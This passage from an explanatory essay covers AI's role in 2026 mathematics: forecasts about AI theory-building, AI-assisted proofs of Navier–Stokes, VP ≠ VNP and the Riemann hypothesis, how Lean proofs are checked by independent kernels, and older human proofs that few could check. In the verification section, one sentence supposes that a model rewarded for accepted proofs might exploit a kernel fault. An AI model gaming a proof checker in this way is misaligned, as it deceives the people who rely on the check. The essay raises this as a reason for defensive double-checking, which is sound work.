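Brown was among the first. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes him as saying that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Brown works for OpenAI and had no obvious reason to play down its model.

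On 12 August 2026 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers published a more detailed analysis, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He noticed that nearly all of the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples, each a single object with some unexpected property. An AI searching for such an object has what The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* calls "permission to keep guessing until you have it".

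Gowers doubted that the logical form of the question was the explanation. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this is a claim that a certain number exists, but nobody would call it an example, because finding the number was not the hard part. He suggested instead that AI does well where broad knowledge and many attempts are enough, and that people have the advantage when they need a good "nose" for which attempts are making progress.

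A good sense of which moves to try greatly shortens the search for a proof. If every step has ten plausible moves, a 20-step proof is one of 10<sup>20</sup> paths. Someone who can narrow each choice to two moves has only about a million paths to search. Gowers found that ChatGPT lacked this sense. It would reduce a question to a narrower one. This sounded promising, but after five such reductions it was no closer to an answer.

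He thought AI would probably acquire it quite soon, and he would be convinced that it had if a machine-made proof surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. The problem concerns how large a set of points can be if no three lie on a line in a particular kind of space. The method was completely unlike anything he had considered trying, and it led to a rush of further work. Even the idea behind such a machine-made proof, though, might come from some obscure paper that the model had read.

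Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, published the essay *The end of mathematics* on 11 August. Schneier and Rafi cite it, along with Gowers's essay, to support a more hopeful view of the profession than many mathematicians held. Litt covers similar ground in *Daniel Litt*, a conversation from 1 September (Li and Litt, 2026), where he says that models can calculate, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but still struggle with intuition, theory-building and finding the right questions.

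Litt has changed his mind about AI before. In March 2025 he gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026 that he expected to lose. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that he later conceded a major bet, probably this one.

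Schneier and Rafi wrote on 28 August that AI's results so far were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. They had seen no AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. They expected that to change, and guessed that it would happen sooner rather than later.

#### Navier–Stokes

Eleven days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. OpenAI says it can. Smithsonian Magazine describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it, and The New York Times ran the headline *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

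This was the first Millennium problem that AI solved, but it did little to change the picture Gowers had described. The solution is an example of a flow that breaks down. The method was also largely human, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. The proof uses a forcing term, an outside push on the fluid that the mathematician chooses. Scientific American explains that the prize problem as written allows this, but many experts had in mind a fluid left to itself, and it isn't clear that the method can work without the push.

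Buckmaster and Alpöge had recently used a similar method. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI denies their work influenced its proof. OpenAI staff carried ideas between teams of agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

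#### VP ≠ VNP

The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November, are a more demanding test. The problem compares the permanent with the determinant. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the minus signs make shortcuts possible, so the determinant of an n-by-n table takes roughly n<sup>3</sup> steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take at least about 2<sup>n</sup>. For a 50-by-50 table, that is 125,000 steps compared with about 10<sup>15</sup>.

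Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1970s whether the permanent has a shortcut too. VP is, roughly, the class of quantities computable with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. According to the theorem, the permanent is outside VP, so it has no shortcut.

AI reached this result in stages. One of OpenAI's ten August results showed that any formula for the permanent must have size at least roughly n<sup>4</sup>/log n. The bound on expressing permanents as determinants followed in October. The November theorem went beyond both, less than four months after the August result.

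Searching for examples doesn't help here, because the theorem is about all possible methods of calculation. Many specialists had also expected to need new theory, and some had spent more than 20 years developing one, geometric complexity theory, with this problem in mind. In early December the proofs were less than two weeks old, too recent for specialists to have settled whether they contain new concepts or use old ones in an unexpected way. New concepts would be strong evidence of theory-building. If the proofs use only old concepts, then known techniques reach much further than specialists believed, and any plateau would be correspondingly higher.

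#### Which forecasts lasted

| Date | Statement | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Litt bets that AI won't write papers as good as 2025's best by 2030 (Marginal Revolution) | Litt had expected to lose since February |
| August 2026 | Brown says AI has solved no Millennium problems yet (thezvi) | AI had solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis |
| August 2026 | Brown says Astra isn't building new branches or posing interesting conjectures (Alberto) | No clear example of either |
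| 12 August 2026 | Gowers finds that the most notable results are mostly examples | Several of the most important were general theorems |
| 28 August 2026 | Schneier and Rafi have seen no substantial new framework | The tree-based code for Unique Games was the nearest thing to one |

Claims about which problems AI could solve went out of date within weeks. Claims about its ability to develop new theory have lasted longer, but nobody has tested them as hard. Laboratories mostly gave their models famous problems, and working on those offers little opportunity to start a new field.

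The tree-based code surprised a leading specialist, so it may come close to passing Gowers's test. But Gowers also wanted a method that people would come to find natural and then use on other problems, and people are only beginning to understand this one.

### Nobody knows everything that humans know

Even if AI never goes beyond techniques that some person already has, it would still be ahead of every individual. If mathematics had 1,000 specialities and every mathematician knew three of them, there would be about 166 million possible combinations of three. Even 100,000 mathematicians, no two with the same three, would cover less than 0.1 per cent of those combinations. Collaborators can cover more, but they first have to suspect that their specialities are related. A model that had learned all 1,000 would cover every combination.

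People would fall permanently behind in breadth, but not in depth. Every technique in a machine's proof would have human specialists who could explain it, so a person could learn the background to any particular result within a career, although a very long proof might take years to read. The plateau view therefore contradicts Borretti's prediction that the frontier will move more than a lifetime away. It is much less encouraging for mathematicians who hope to keep finding results before the machines do.

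Yuen has already been in that position. Astra solved a problem for him about games in which two separated players share quantum particles and cannot always win. The problem was how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a slow rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially. Astra's proof starts from his paper and gets past its limits with tricks that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion". He guessed that he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought to try that approach.

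## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before anyone understood it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no paper. Nobody could have checked it by reading it, whereas Yuen thought he could check Astra's calculations in an afternoon. Within a day, mathematicians other than Alpöge had established that the proof was correct, though neither they nor he could explain it from beginning to end.

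### What Alpöge proved

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the endless sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> and so on. At s = 2, it comes to about 1.645. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every point of the complex plane except 1, where the sum grows without limit. The extended function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These well-understood zeros, called trivial zeros, lie outside the strip. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the other zeros lie on the strip's centre line.

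Alpöge's proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, as OpenAI's weaker October result did. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to wider families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

Almost nobody had thought the hypothesis was false. Pagel notes that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and mathematicians had spent a century proving results that assume it. According to Maier, thousands of these have been published. Those that needed only the cases Alpöge proved no longer depend on an assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

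### How Alpöge and Claude worked

In August, Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeros. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, and Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof.

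Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but Alpöge, a number theorist who had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, guided Claude through repeated attempts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's description of months of such work. Alpöge dates the successful attempt from 6 October to 16 November. He saw that two ideas that worked together in a much simpler problem might also work together here, and he chose the setting in which to try them. Claude then supplied steps from areas he had never mastered. By his own account, Claude was far ahead of him by the end, and he could only paraphrase its summary of some parts of the proof.

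Alpöge also got a clue from OpenAI's published results, where he recognised one argument as a weaker form of a method he went on to use. His timeline begins on the day of OpenAI's release. This is some evidence that machine-made mathematics speeds up the creation of more, though here a person made the connection.

He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Someone who read 20 pages a day for 250 days a year would need 50 years to finish it, which is longer than a career. But the length overstates the difficulty. When Alpöge looked at the first theorem, its proof began by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2.

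### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proof at Imperial College London, had set out four questions people should ask before accepting that Lean has confirmed a theorem. He wrote the post with OpenAI's October release in mind. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its library answered the questions for Alpöge's proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

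Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. A false statement like this does limited harm because nobody can prove it, but a true statement that is weaker than the paper's theorem is more dangerous. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code and says that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That would leave about 250 main results checked in Lean, compared with the 300 reported in October.

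For the Riemann hypothesis this question is easy, because the statement is short and older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year earlier. If the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor the point 1, then the horizontal position of s is 1/2. The statement excludes the point 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

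The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new with the release and need more careful reading. Some of these functions have zeros on the left edge of the strip, at horizontal position 0. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that two of the statements exclude these zeros only because they use "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. For the rest, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his explanation of why all five of the release's main theorems correctly express the intended results.

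Next, somebody has to compile the code, which means running Lean on every file to turn it into elementary logical steps. This can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of Alpöge's files without an error on the day of the release, and dozens of other people soon did the same.

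The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have read. A file could redefine the zeta function and still call its theorem "Riemann hypothesis", or it could assume what it is supposed to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also reports that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

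Last, the proof might exploit a fault in the kernel. Lean's developers published an account of such a fault in August 2026, and a model that training rewards for every accepted proof has a reason to find the next one. The remedy is to have other kernels repeat the check:

1. Lean exports the whole proof as a plain list of definitions and logical steps. Sutherland's list takes up 62 gigabytes. It contains none of the original code, so it cannot run hidden instructions on the computer that checks it.
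2. A kernel that other people wrote separately, often in another programming language, reads the list and checks every step again.
3. If both accept it, a false proof would have had to get past two programs that are unlikely to share the same fault.

Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. Sutherland's run of nanoda took 28 minutes. Two other kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Some older versions of these checkers could not read the list of definitions and theorems because it contained a kind of definition they did not support, but no kernel found a mistake.

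### The main idea

The proof uses a sum that measures how far the primes up to x are above or below their expected distribution. Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to this sum. The wave from a zero to the right of the centre line would grow faster than √x and swing both up and down, so an upper limit of about √x on the sum is enough to rule out such a zero.

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated map of the code, divides the argument into three steps. The first establishes the upper limit over stretches of numbers from Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, for instance from a million to a billion, with Y as large as anyone likes. The second uses this limit to show that there are no zeros to the right of the centre line. The third uses the symmetry of the zeros to rule out zeros on the left as well. Mathematicians understand the last two steps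 well, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the first.

To get the limit, Alpöge and Claude adapted Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, a mathematician might construct a polynomial of degree 1,000 that equals 0 at every solution. Such a polynomial has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial vanishes ten times at each solution, as (x − 3)<sup>10</sup> does at 3, each solution counts as ten of those zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. A polynomial of the same degree that vanishes more times at each solution gives a tighter limit.

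This repeated vanishing, or multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating the polynomial, and nobody knows a useful way to differentiate a whole number such as 7. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift imitates a little more multiplicity. A sum over the primes up to x needs about √x lifts, or about 1,000 when x is a million.

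Number theorists have known Stepanov's method and theta lifts for decades. The proof appears to be new in using one to replace a missing ingredient in the other, with a chain that gets longer as x grows. Most of the remaining material is also existing theory. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetric functions. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

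So far this fits the careful version of the plateau view, in which AI combines ideas that people already have, though it also shows how far such combinations can go. The chain of lifts might still become a separate theory, and Alpöge expects the method to extend to more L-functions, but in early December it had only one use. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains other connections or techniques that nobody has found yet.

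### From 50 years to a few weeks

Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the proof online by 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide uses the style of classical number theory and covers only the zeta function. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems.

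The guide reduces the main inequality, the hard part of the proof, to 13 numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore see why the Riemann hypothesis follows if the hypotheses hold, but has to rely on the Lean proof for the rest.

Volunteers also tried to shorten the code. The technology writer Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have saved only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. A specialist who already knows those theories has far less to learn than one might expect from the line count.

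On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite that proves the same five theorems. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and an edition with explanations for human readers has about 300,000. The original's final argument alone had more than a million lines, much of which must also have been padding. The compact edition builds in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that six kernels accepted it.

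Jay estimates how long the compact edition would be in prose by assuming the same number of lines per page as in Alpöge's 250,000-page draft. The table applies that ratio to both editions.

| Version | Length | Reading time at 20 pages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's unpublished prose draft | Over 250,000 pages | 50 years |
| Rewritten proof, readable edition | 300,000 lines, or about 5,100 pages | 1 year |
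| Rewritten proof, compact edition | 76,000 lines, or about 1,300 pages | 13 weeks |
| Rubinstein's guide, with 13 hypotheses unproved | 265 pages | Under 3 weeks |

The study times for the rewritten proof are probably too low, because its compact edition packs more into each line than the original did and few people can absorb 20 pages of new mathematics in a day. Still, in five days the time needed to study the shortest complete version fell from more than a working lifetime to something like a few months or years. The rewriting, much of it done by a machine, merged layers in the sense used in the backlog calculation.

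People have begun to teach the proof as well. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk by Thorne, a number theorist, that nearly overfilled a lecture theatre in Cambridge. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not recognised it.

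Tao had ranked the Riemann proof last of three results from 20 November by how well people had digested them. The first was a readable proof that an idealised fluid without friction can break down. The second was a rougher paper, also with a Lean proof, showing that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a breakdown without any outside push. It settles the version of the problem left open by OpenAI's September solution. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest but thought having a human author to ask would help.

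### Does an unread proof give knowledge?

Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true have never followed its proof and rely on specialists who have. On 21 November no specialist had followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, so everyone was relying on the kernels. But people wrote the kernels and know which logical rules they apply. Mathematicians therefore seem to have known that the hypothesis was true before they knew why, just as someone who multiplies two 20-digit numbers on a calculator knows the answer because they have good reason to trust the method.

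A readable proof can give less certainty than that. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, several people using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours.

What people want from mathematics determines how much is missing when a proof gives certainty but no explanation. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics for its consistency and reliability in support of science, and an unread formal proof provides both. Tao (2026) raised a different concern about the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Its answer would not radically change how anyone forecasts the weather, so the problem was valuable mainly for the advances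 that could come from working on it. An AI solution might settle the question and still spoil the problem as a source of those advances. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. That could happen only if answers were all mathematicians cared about.

A year before the proof, Yu and Jia (2025) proposed in *Truth Without Comprehension* that every proof must have at least one version its reader can handle. They expected machines to produce proofs that nobody could read, and feared that mathematicians would rubber-stamp them. They call their rule a "meta-axiom" because it applies to proofs rather than to numbers or sets.

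Each reader has a budget β, such as the time they can spend, and a tolerance δ for lost meaning. A proof P satisfies the rule for that reader if some version Q meets three conditions:

- reading or checking Q costs at most β;
- the difference in meaning between P and Q is at most δ;
- the reader accepts Q.

A short version of a proof can replace long stretches of reasoning with digital fingerprints of the parts a machine has checked. Rubinstein's guide takes a similar approach. A number theorist can read the outline in three weeks and rely on Lean to check the 13 hypotheses.

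Yu and Jia admit that there is no agreed way to measure lost meaning, and this is a serious gap. "Lean has checked this theorem" is accurate and quick to read, so a reader with a high enough δ would have to count it as a version of the proof. Without a measure of meaning, the rule cannot distinguish an explanation from a certificate. Yu and Jia also worry that only people with expensive computers could afford the most faithful versions.

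A readable version may also differ from the argument the machine checked, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but any guide that people now write could differ from the checked proof.

The most basic objection is that some proofs may have no readable version, and adopting a rule will not create one. Logicians have shown that some long proofs cannot be shortened much within a given system. Yu and Jia accepted that mathematics might then split into a part that people can understand and a part that they cannot. They thought it plausible that AI was already writing proofs that nobody could compress much, and warned that pruning them might break the machine's check. The volunteers' trimmed version of Alpöge's proof did fail to compile, but Sernau and colleagues then rewrote the proof at about half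 a per cent of its original length. Nobody could have known from the files released on 20 November that it could be shortened so much, so mathematicians could not have used Yu and Jia's rule that day to decide whether to accept it. They could use the kernels' check, because the hypothesis has an exact formal statement, which much of AI research lacks.

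## Two human-made theories that few people could check

People working without AI have also produced mathematics that hardly anyone else could check. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups. They shared its basic ideas, but the proof became too long for almost anyone to read in full. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University wrote inter-universal Teichmüller theory alone and in far fewer pages, but specialists still disagree about whether its central argument works.

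### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite group has a limited number of operations, such as the four rotations that leave a square looking the same. Mathematicians can break every finite group down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as they can factorise 12 into the primes 2 × 2 × 3. Unlike primes, the same simple groups can combine to give different results. The four rotations of a square and the four symmetries of an oblong both break down into two copies of the two-element group. But doing any symmetry of the oblong twice returns it to where it started, while a quarter-turn of the square must be done four times to do the same.

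Testa (2026) gives the complete list of finite simple groups:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps;
- the groups of Lie type, which mathematicians build from matrices over finite number systems;
- 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of these families. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements.

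To prove that the list is complete, mathematicians suppose that some simple group is missing and take the smallest one. Any smaller simple group inside it must be on the list, which tells them a lot about the missing group's structure. They then show, case by case, that this group was on the list after all.

Mathematicians who overlook a case when classifying simple groups may miss a group. John Thompson overlooked one in a series of papers on one class of simple groups, and so missed the Tits group, which has 17,971,200 elements. In the last paper of the series, in 1974, he reported the mistake himself, repaired the argument and added the group to his theorem.

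Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, expected the proof to fill at least 5,000 journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of those pages already existed. A set of study notes, also titled *Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, puts the final total at about 15,000 pages. Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups* puts it at tens of thousands, in several hundred articles published mostly between 1955 and 2004. At 20 pages a working day, 15,000 pages would take three years to read, and checking them would take much longer. One person could do this within a career, but few would devote that many years to a theorem that others had declared proved.

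### A gap that lasted two decades

Gorenstein declared in 1983 that mathematicians had completed the classification in February 1981. The Klein Project reports that sceptics doubted this from the start. The proof was still incomplete for quasithin groups, which roughly resemble small groups of matrices over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but never finished or published the work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a new proof of the quasithin case in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages, and found no new simple groups.

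Other mathematicians used the classification throughout those years. This is normal, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), because no researcher can personally check every result they need. They rely instead on people they know and journals they trust. Here the specialists were right about the theorem, but they had told everyone else that the proof was complete when it lacked more than 1,200 pages. In *Big mathematics* (2026), Remmert and Waldecker suggest that the classification may be the first example of "big mathematics", a collaboration across countries and generations. They are studying how trust and consensus worked within it.

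### Rewriting the proof before its experts died

Solomon (2001), in *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups*, calls the classification a 110-year project. Solomon has spent much of his career rewriting the proof. In the early 1980s, he, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began a "second-generation" version to bring the argument together in one series of books. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, with Inna Capdeboscq as a coauthor of the later ones, and the series is still unfinished.

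The authors had good reason to hurry. Once Gorenstein had declared the theorem complete, students had less reason to enter the field, and the people who had developed its methods in the 1960s and 1970s were aging. Their papers left out some of what they knew, such as which argument to try when a familiar one fails. Without their help, a younger mathematician who found a gap might have to reconstruct the method before repairing the proof.

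This differs from Borretti's scenario, in which new mathematics appears faster than people can learn it. The list of finite simple groups did not grow after 1981, but the proof became harder to check because fewer people knew how it worked. Mathematicians also get more credit for new theorems than for rewriting old ones. Collas (2026) similarly argues, about mathematics in the age of AI, that shared understanding cannot be mass-produced and that institutions have never known how to value it.

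A formal proof could preserve some of this knowledge. So far mathematicians have formalised an important early part of the classification, the odd order theorem, which implies that every simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Walter Feit and Thompson took 255 pages to prove it in 1963. Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a formal proof in 2012, after six years with another proof checker, Coq. According to Reservoir (2026), the index of Lean packages, a Lean proof followed on 15 July 2026. The Lean proof also proves a version of the theorem that Lean users had written independently as a test problem.

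Those 255 pages are less than 2 per cent of the original 15,000. In October 2026, Hales included the odd order theorem among examples of formalised theorems, but not the whole classification, and no complete formal proof of it appears to have been published since. One Lean user wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that people had no hope of formalising anything so long, but that AI might soon do it because the arguments need less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem. That now looks realistic, because Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalised that theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

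### The abc conjecture

Mochizuki developed his theory to prove a conjecture about addition and prime factors. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. If d is the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime counted once, then c is usually smaller than d, but there are exceptions.

| a + b = c | Different primes | d | Power of d that gives c |
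|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 11 = 15 | 2, 3, 5, 11 | 330 | 0.47 |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 2, 3 | 6 | 1.23 |
| 3 + 125 = 128 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.43 |
| 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 | 2, 3, 23, 109 | 15,042 | 1.63 |

O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, gives the exact statement: for every ε greater than 0, only finitely many triples have c greater than d<sup>1+ε</sup>. In terms of the table, the conjecture is that only finitely many triples have a power above 1.1, 1.01 or any other limit greater than 1. A limit of exactly 1 would not work, because infinitely many triples exceed it.

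Number theorists care about the conjecture because so much follows from it. For example, a version in which the power never reaches 2 would, if proved, establish Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent from 6 upwards. If x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> and the three numbers have no common factor, then d is at most xyz, which is less than z<sup>3</sup>. So z<sup>n</sup> would be less than d<sup>2</sup>, and therefore less than z<sup>6</sup>, which means n would have to be less than 6.

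### A new vocabulary

In August 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that ended with a proof of the abc conjecture. They relied on years of his earlier work. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) lists 17 earlier papers that a complete formal proof would have to cover. Readers also had to learn terms such as "Hodge theater", "prime-strip" and "log-theta-lattice" for objects that were new to most number theorists.

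The idea starts from the fact that taking powers preserves multiplication but not addition. For instance, (2 × 3)<sup>2</sup> equals 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup>, but (2 + 3)<sup>2</sup> is 25, while 2<sup>2</sup> + 3<sup>2</sup> is 13. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links each number in one copy to its Nth power in the other. Multiplication then matches across the link, but addition does not. He argues that he can still describe enough of one copy's addition in terms of the other's if he allows a small error.

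He applies this to an elliptic curve built from a, b and c. The curve's "height" measures roughly how large the numbers in its equation are, and taking Nth powers multiplies the height by N. If Mochizuki is right that the height also stays the same apart from a small error, it can't be very large. With N = 10 and an error of at most 90, a height h would satisfy 10h ≤ h + 90, so h could be at most 10. In the real proof, the error depends on d, and the limit on the height gives a limit on c.

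Few people outside Mochizuki's circle could follow the details. O'Neil argued in November 2012 that anyone who announces a proof has a duty to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out themselves. Some mathematicians still tried to understand it. Oxford held a workshop in 2015 at which number theorists new to the theory presented Mochizuki's earlier papers to each other, and Kyoto held another in 2016. Kiran Kedlaya, who attended the Oxford workshop, found it very enlightening but says in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that it produced no breakthrough.

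Mochizuki describes a vicious circle in which people won't study the papers seriously until they are confident that the theory is correct, but can't become confident without studying them.

### The objection to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. That September they published their objection to the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives the inequality that limits the height. Stix called the problem a "serious, unfixable gap" in Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018).

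Mochizuki compares heights in several copies of the number line. Scholze and Stix argued that each copy has its own scale, so he has to convert between them, and that his conversions are inconsistent, like a series of currency exchanges that starts with one euro and ends with ten. They argued that removing the inconsistency means allowing for a large extra factor. In the simplified example, this would change the inequality 10h ≤ h + 90 to 10h ≤ 10h + 90, which is true for every h and so doesn't limit h.

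Mochizuki replied that they had treated separate copies of an object as the same. In his view, the inconsistency appears only when someone puts everything into a single number system, which his theory deliberately avoids. He later wrote a 65-page manuscript about the difference between "and" and "or" in his argument, insisting that the two copies must satisfy their conditions simultaneously.

The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling the papers. Publication changed few minds. *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a blog post from that year, said that most mathematicians had moved on and that only a small group in Kyoto and Nottingham still accepted the proof. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) attributes the objections to "mathematical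 misunderstandings" and contrasts professional training with "hallucinations" of the kind ChatGPT produces.

Other experts agree with neither side. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona argued that the published proof was incomplete but his own related theory could complete it. Both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected this. Some specialists in anabelian geometry, the area Mochizuki's theory grew out of, use parts of his work and take little interest in abc.

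### Attempts to formalise the theory

Lean had already resolved doubts about one difficult new theory. In December 2020 Scholze asked for help checking a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led a team that finished a formal proof in July 2022. The success inspired Fumiharu Kato to start the LANA ("Lean for anabelian geometry") project. Commelin, Topaz and Kedlaya joined, along with Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who knows his theory well.

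The project began in earnest in September 2024. Hoshi spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others, including the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. When the team announced the project in March 2026, Topaz said they could now describe the difficulty precisely enough to write it in Lean but could not get past it. He did not know whether they had found a gap in the proof or reached the limit of their own understanding. Hoshi acknowledged that many members still saw "some insurmountable wall".

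The project's interim report followed in July. It agrees that the conversions Scholze and Stix described are inconsistent, but it argues that Mochizuki's strategy depends entirely on a compatibility condition, numbered (9-1), and not on those conversions. The LANA team has no proof of this condition but says it is "not manifestly false".

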